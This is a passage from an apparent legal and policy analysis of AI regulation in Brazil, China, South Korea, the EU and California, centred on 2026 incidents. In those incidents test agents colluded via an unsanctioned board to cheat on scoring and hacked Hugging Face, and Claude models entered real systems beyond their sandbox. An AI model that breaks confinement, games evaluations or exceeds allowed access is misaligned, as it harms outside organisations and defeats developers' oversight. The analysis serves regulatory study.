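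Brazil's constitution then complicated the ANPD's role. Only the president may propose laws that give federal agencies new functions, so a bill that began in the Senate was open to challenge. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill on the regulatory system. The bill, reproduced in IAB Nacional (2026), puts a council at the top, with the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD as members. Lawyers also disagree about how far a regulator for sectors that have no authority of their own may set guidelines that other sectors' authorities have to follow, a question discussed in a legal opinion from the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

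Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024)). It also shelved the Chamber's 2021 bill, which the new text replaced (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's special committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil has summarised. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026)). In late August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still listed the bill among the projects of its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro. Bills from the Senate survive a change of legislature in the Chamber, so an election cannot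 end this one the way the close of a session ended Canada's.

A Chamber committee has approved smaller bills that also draw on data protection. One would entitle consumers to human review of automated decisions and to deletion of their data (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). Another would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, 2026).

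The Senate's text sets extra duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", a term the EU had already used for such systems. It defines this risk mainly as significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights. Helping someone make a biological weapon would presumably qualify, but a regulator would have to argue that the harm is to those rights.

### China extends its content controls

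In 2000 China's State Council made commercial websites obtain a licence and other websites *file* their details with the authorities. It also listed nine kinds of forbidden content, such as material that endangers national unity, and made website operators responsible for removing it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, later took over much of this work. Rules issued in 2018 also required a *security assessment* for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", such as forums, chat groups and live streams.

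That phrase appears in each of the three sets of rules on AI that followed:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, voices and video, have applied since January 2023. They require labels on content that might mislead the public, and checks on users' real identities.
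- Interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023. A company that offers a public chatbot counts as responsible for the content it produces, and must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence opinion.

The link between earlier law and AI regulation is much clearer in China than in Canada. The regulator, the filing procedure and the test for who must file all came from content control. Almost any government might want to know which algorithms companies use, but few would make companies file based on whether a service can mobilise society. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

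China also had a data protection law, which took effect in November 2021 and resembles the GDPR in several places. Article 24 lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated means if these greatly affect their rights, and ask for an explanation. The algorithm rules of 2022 require companies to offer recommendations that ignore users' personal characteristics. The CAC coordinates enforcement of the data protection law as well, so China had no separate data protection authority to compete with it over regulating AI.

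China's generative AI measures became weaker between draft and final text. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued in July, only requires them to take effective steps to improve it. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption, which covers internal deployment, follows from the law's focus on what the public sees.

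Frontier risks entered China's AI rules through technical standards. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published security requirements for generative AI services. The committee listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and told companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. It also briefly urged companies to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself, and for models that help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these.

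In September 2024 the same committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered misuse for weapons and loss of human control at more length. A second version a year later expanded on both. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but gives no details.

China's AI rules grew out of content control, which gives them one advantage for frontier safety. Companies must already submit test results before they launch a public chatbot, and the CAC can refuse approval. If the CAC wanted to test whether chatbots help with pathogens, it could add questions to the existing tests. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has no power to approve models before release. So far the Chinese tests mainly cover political content.

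### South Korea writes a basic act

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act dates from 2011, and an independent commission has been its main enforcer since 2020. In April 2021, two years before Italy acted on a chatbot, the commission fined the start-up Scatter Lab about 103 million won (some $92,000). Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Iruda on people's private messages from another of its apps. In February 2025 the commission got DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores for about two months. Since March 2024 people have also been able to refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect their rights, or demand an explanation.

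Despite this experience, the commission has no role in enforcing the AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT administers. The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, merging nineteen bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The commission continues to enforce its own act against AI companies.

The form of the law helps to explain this. A Korean "basic act" typically sets national goals, creates a committee and requires a ministry to write a plan every few years. The bills also went through the Assembly's science and technology committee, which oversees the science ministry. Regulation is only one part of the law, and the rest promotes AI through data centres, training and support for small companies. Path dependence fits here too, but the law grew out of industrial policy, and Korea's strong data protection authority had little effect on it.

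South Korea's AI Basic Act has three main sets of duties. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results where technically possible and arrange human oversight. These providers need only "endeavour" to assess the effect on people's rights. Developers of very large systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

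The decree under the act sets the threshold for these last duties at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure and equal to California's. It also sets conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could harm people. South Korea's act is one of the few national laws with binding duties for the largest models, but when it took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met the test. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the failure.

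### How much can four countries show?

The four countries differ in political system, industry and timing, any of which might explain differences in their AI laws. They also watched the EU closely. Canada's minister proposed amendments that would have brought AIDA closer to the European draft, and Brazil's bill and South Korea's act have risk categories much like the EU's. A resemblance between these texts and the AI Act is therefore weak evidence of what each country's older laws would have produced without the EU's influence.

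Crum distinguishes two ways in which European rules spread. Under the "Brussels effect", other countries use EU law as a template and companies apply it worldwide because the EU's market is so large. Under what he calls experimentalist governance, regulators watch one another and copy selectively. He expected the AI Act to spread in the second way, although he thought in 2025 that it was too early to measure the Act's influence. The four countries mostly fit his expectation. One reason is that countries that match the GDPR can receive data from Europe more easily, whereas matching the AI Act brings no comparable benefit.

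None of the four countries built its AI law around the CE mark, harmonised standards and compulsory conformity assessment, although the Korean act supports voluntary certification. This would make sense if the EU chose these tools because it already had the institutions to run them, but other governments may simply have considered them expensive.

Each of these countries had a body enforcing data protection when it drafted its AI rules, but only Brazil proposed to give a specialised data protection authority the lead. The theory that an existing agency usually gets the new work fits Brazil, China and South Korea, but it does not predict which agency. To explain that, one has to look at who drafted the rules: data protection scholars in Brazil, the internet regulator in China and a science committee in South Korea.

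The timing of each country's AI rules explains their coverage of frontier risks better than its earlier laws do. Canada drafted AIDA in 2022, before most legislators had heard of such risks, and its definition of harm did not cover them. South Korea passed its act seven months after it hosted an international AI safety summit in Seoul, and included duties for the largest models. China's first standard to mention self-replicating AI came three months after the Bletchley summit, which Chinese officials had attended. The earlier laws seem to have had more influence on where each country put these risks, such as among fundamental rights in Brazil and in an annex to content control rules in China.

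## 2025 and 2026: what the inherited rules can reach when a frontier model goes wrong

By July 2026 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and California's SB 53 for six months. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and Anthropic then discovered that its own models had done something similar. No customer was involved in either case, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. Laws written to govern sales, decisions about people or personal data are poorly suited to such events. A year earlier, the EU had tried to overcome some of those limits with a code of practice.

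### The code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the negotiators, short of time, did not settle how. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office worked on the details for most of a year, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose a systemic risk, and it names four risks they must always examine:

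- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it easier to build or use such weapons.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

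Weapons, hacking and control problems appear only in a recital of the Act, so the code brings them much closer to a duty. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter. A draft from December 2024 included large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, but the experts removed it in the next version. Discrimination is the risk closest to data protection law and to the Act's list of high-risk uses, so here the code moved further from the older laws than the Act did.

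A provider that follows the safety chapter takes these steps:

1. It writes a safety and security framework. This defines levels of capability for each risk, the safeguards each level calls for, and how the company will judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. It tests each model during development and before release. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe, or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators.
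3. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. It gives the AI Office the framework and a report on each model that explains the decision to release it.
5. It watches for serious incidents and reports them within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The company decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does in a GDPR impact assessment and under SB 53. But the AI Office is better placed than a regulator under the GDPR, because it receives the company's reasoning for every model. The public may get only a summary.

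About two dozen companies were on the code's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although France and Germany had pushed for self-regulation partly on behalf of such companies. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It therefore has to show compliance in another way.

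The code largely solves the problem of intended purpose. It covers a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever purpose the provider states. But the code cannot widen the Act, whose duties fall on companies that place a model on the market.

### Is a model that never leaves the company "placed on the market"?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a system or model and places it on the market. Placing on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. A company that only uses its own model does not supply it to anyone, so on this reading internal deployment falls outside Article 55.

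The phrase and this result both come from product law. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, a prototype still being tested is not on the market, and generally neither is a product that its maker keeps for its own use. A few product laws, such as the machinery rules, do cover own use. The AI Act does the same for AI *systems*, because its term "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, but it does not apply that term to general-purpose *models*.

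The main argument on the other side rests on Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses do count, an interpretation the Commission adopted in its July 2025 guidelines. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products, or produces training data for the next model it will sell, could well be essential. But neither the recital nor the guidelines is binding, and no court has ruled on the point.

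Article 55 also covers risks from a model's *development*, which would be odd if the duties began only with the first sale. Defenders of the narrow reading can reasonably answer that a provider has to look back at development once it decides to sell. But under that reading, nobody has to examine a model that the company never sells.

The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider does with a model after its main training run as part of one model's life. If a company sells one version and keeps another from the same run for itself, the duties might therefore extend to both. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident mentions a separate internal model that attacked OpenAI's own computers. It belonged to the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI calls it a distinct model because its later training differed. Under the guidelines, that difference would not be enough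 to make it a new model.

The narrow reading seems stronger for a research prototype and the broad one for a model that a company relies on to run its products. Lawmakers had a clearer option in Parliament's article on foundation models, which applied before a provider put a model into service as well as before a sale. The presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 still mentioned putting into service, but the final text returned to the usual trigger of product law. This looks like path dependence, since market surveillance and conformity assessment are both built around that trigger, though developers also had an interest in keeping regulators out of their laboratories.

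### The exclusions for research and national security

Two further provisions make it harder to regulate internal models. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither exemption. The Council introduced the exclusion for scientific research, and by December 2022 it wanted to exempt any research and development regarding AI systems. Parliament's narrower version of June 2023 covered only work before a product went on the market, required respect for fundamental rights, and did not apply to tests in real-world conditions. Parliament also wanted to let the Commission adopt rules against abuse of the exemption, but the final text omits that power. Article 2(6) therefore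 comes from the Council and Article 2(8) mostly from Parliament. Negotiators extended both to models when they added general-purpose AI.

The exclusions reflect product law's idea that regulation starts when a product reaches the market, along with a wish to leave universities alone. They don't follow data protection law, since the GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research but still applies to it. When legislators wrote the exclusions, a laboratory test could hardly harm anyone outside the laboratory. They are becoming a case of drift, because their wording has stayed the same while models have become able to break out.

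The exception for real-world tests does not clearly help. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of an AI system *for its intended purpose*, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it complies. A model that gets onto the internet by accident is not in such a trial, so the old concept of intended purpose limits the exception too.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that anyone, including a private contractor, uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission had proposed to exclude only military systems, and the Council added national security. The EU treaties explain most of this because they make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the GDPR has a similar limit for the same reason. But the treaties did not dictate the wording. In 2020 the Court of Justice had held that EU privacy law still applied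 when governments made telecoms companies hand over data for national security. The Council insisted that the exclusion apply whatever the type of organisation, which looks like a response to that ruling.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry keeps its Article 55 duties. A model built only for a security service might never reach the market.

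### What happened in 2026

The OpenAI incident began in a test of AI agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

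Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI reports that it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) describes the main model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI has acknowledged that earlier warning signs could have triggered a faster response.

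METR and Redwood took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation. A regulator with powers to demand documents would not have had to accept those limits.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests involved fictional targets, and Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic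 was still trying to reach the third when it published the report.

A fourth incident came to light in August, seven months after it happened. In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. But in September it concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged Claude Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate.

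Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### Who had to tell whom

Four laws might have required someone to inform a regulator:

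| | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Provider of a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
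| Digital Services Act | No general trigger for incidents; a risk assessment every year and before critical new features | Designated platforms and search engines | Yearly | Commission |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Little is known about formal reports under any of them:

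| | OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Claude models, disclosed July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any duty over Hugging Face's data fell on Hugging Face; no notice known | Any duty fell on the organisations affected; no notice known |
| AI Act | No report known; Commission sent questions in October | No report known; Commission sent questions in October |
| Digital Services Act | No duty: ChatGPT not yet designated | No duty: no chatbot yet designated |
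| SB 53 | State said the incident fell below the reporting threshold | No public finding known |

OpenAI's first disclosure and Anthropic's disclosure both describe contacting the affected organisations, but neither mentions notifying a regulator. The companies may have notified regulators privately, since none of these laws requires them to publish such reports.

The GDPR puts the duty to report a breach on the victim. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, where the attacker hides and a regulator can expect to hear only from the company that lost the data. In Anthropic's case the attacker knew first, and the victims' 72 hours to report could begin only when Anthropic told them. A data protection authority could also ask what legal basis a developer has for personal data that its agent copied from someone else's database. Nobody seems to have tested this.

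The AI Act's definition of a serious incident comes from rules for AI systems. It covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. A break-in that only steals data may not qualify. The code added serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and set a five-day limit for reporting them. Counting from when each company identified what had happened, OpenAI would have had until 25 July and Anthropic until 29 July. Neither deadline applied if the models involved fell outside the Act.

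SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

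Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047 instead. He has a point about reporting. SB 1047 would have counted a critical failure of a developer's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53's narrower rule came from the veto and the negotiations after it, not from older privacy law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's interpretation of SB 53 also matters elsewhere.

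American bills suggest that an exception for testing does not need a product safety law behind it. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example, though the draft was dated 13 July, before the incident became public. Yet the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and reporting it each time would be pointless. That reason no longer applies once a model enters someone else's computer, but the bill's wording does not distinguish the two situations.

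The GDPR, the code and SB 53 also start their deadlines when a company becomes aware of a problem, so no deadline runs while a problem goes unnoticed. Anthropic, for example, found the fourth Claude incident only while assembling records for METR.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

No chatbot had been designated under the Digital Services Act when these incidents happened. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the act's special duties, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

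Chatbots inside large platforms were already subject to these duties. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. Designation subjects ChatGPT to yearly assessment, audit and publication requirements that Article 55 of the AI Act lacks. OpenAI must also give outside researchers access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. The maximum fine is twice the AI Act's limit for general-purpose models.

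It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission did not separate the chat function from the search function, whereas it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" even if the designation doesn't cover it. The difficulty comes from fitting a new service into a category from 2022, which applied only because ChatGPT had added web search.

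A chatbot that helps users plan an attack could count as a systemic risk to public security, but a prototype in a hacking test could not, because it is not part of the service people use.

### California turns to older law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Other state attorneys general also demanded information. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says OpenAI had "released" the model, which contradicts OpenAI's account. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission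 would step up a probe of several developers.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than any AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much as the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a whole community.

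The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. It also alleges that the company withheld details from the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

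The older laws have advantages for the state because neither requires 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, or depends on whether OpenAI had released the model. The deception claim resembles the Federal Trade Commission's cases over broken privacy policies, since it depends on whether a company kept its safety promises. The unfairness claim is more novel. If it succeeds, careless testing of a frontier model could be unlawful in California even if the company had promised nothing.

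SB 53 also relies on developers' own promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of departing from its framework when it launched a coding model in February, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar complaint the group made in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty.

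Suing under general law is slow and uncertain. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money, because a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests its models, while SB 53 lets the state do little more than seek a fine. But the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires case by case, using evidence largely from the company.
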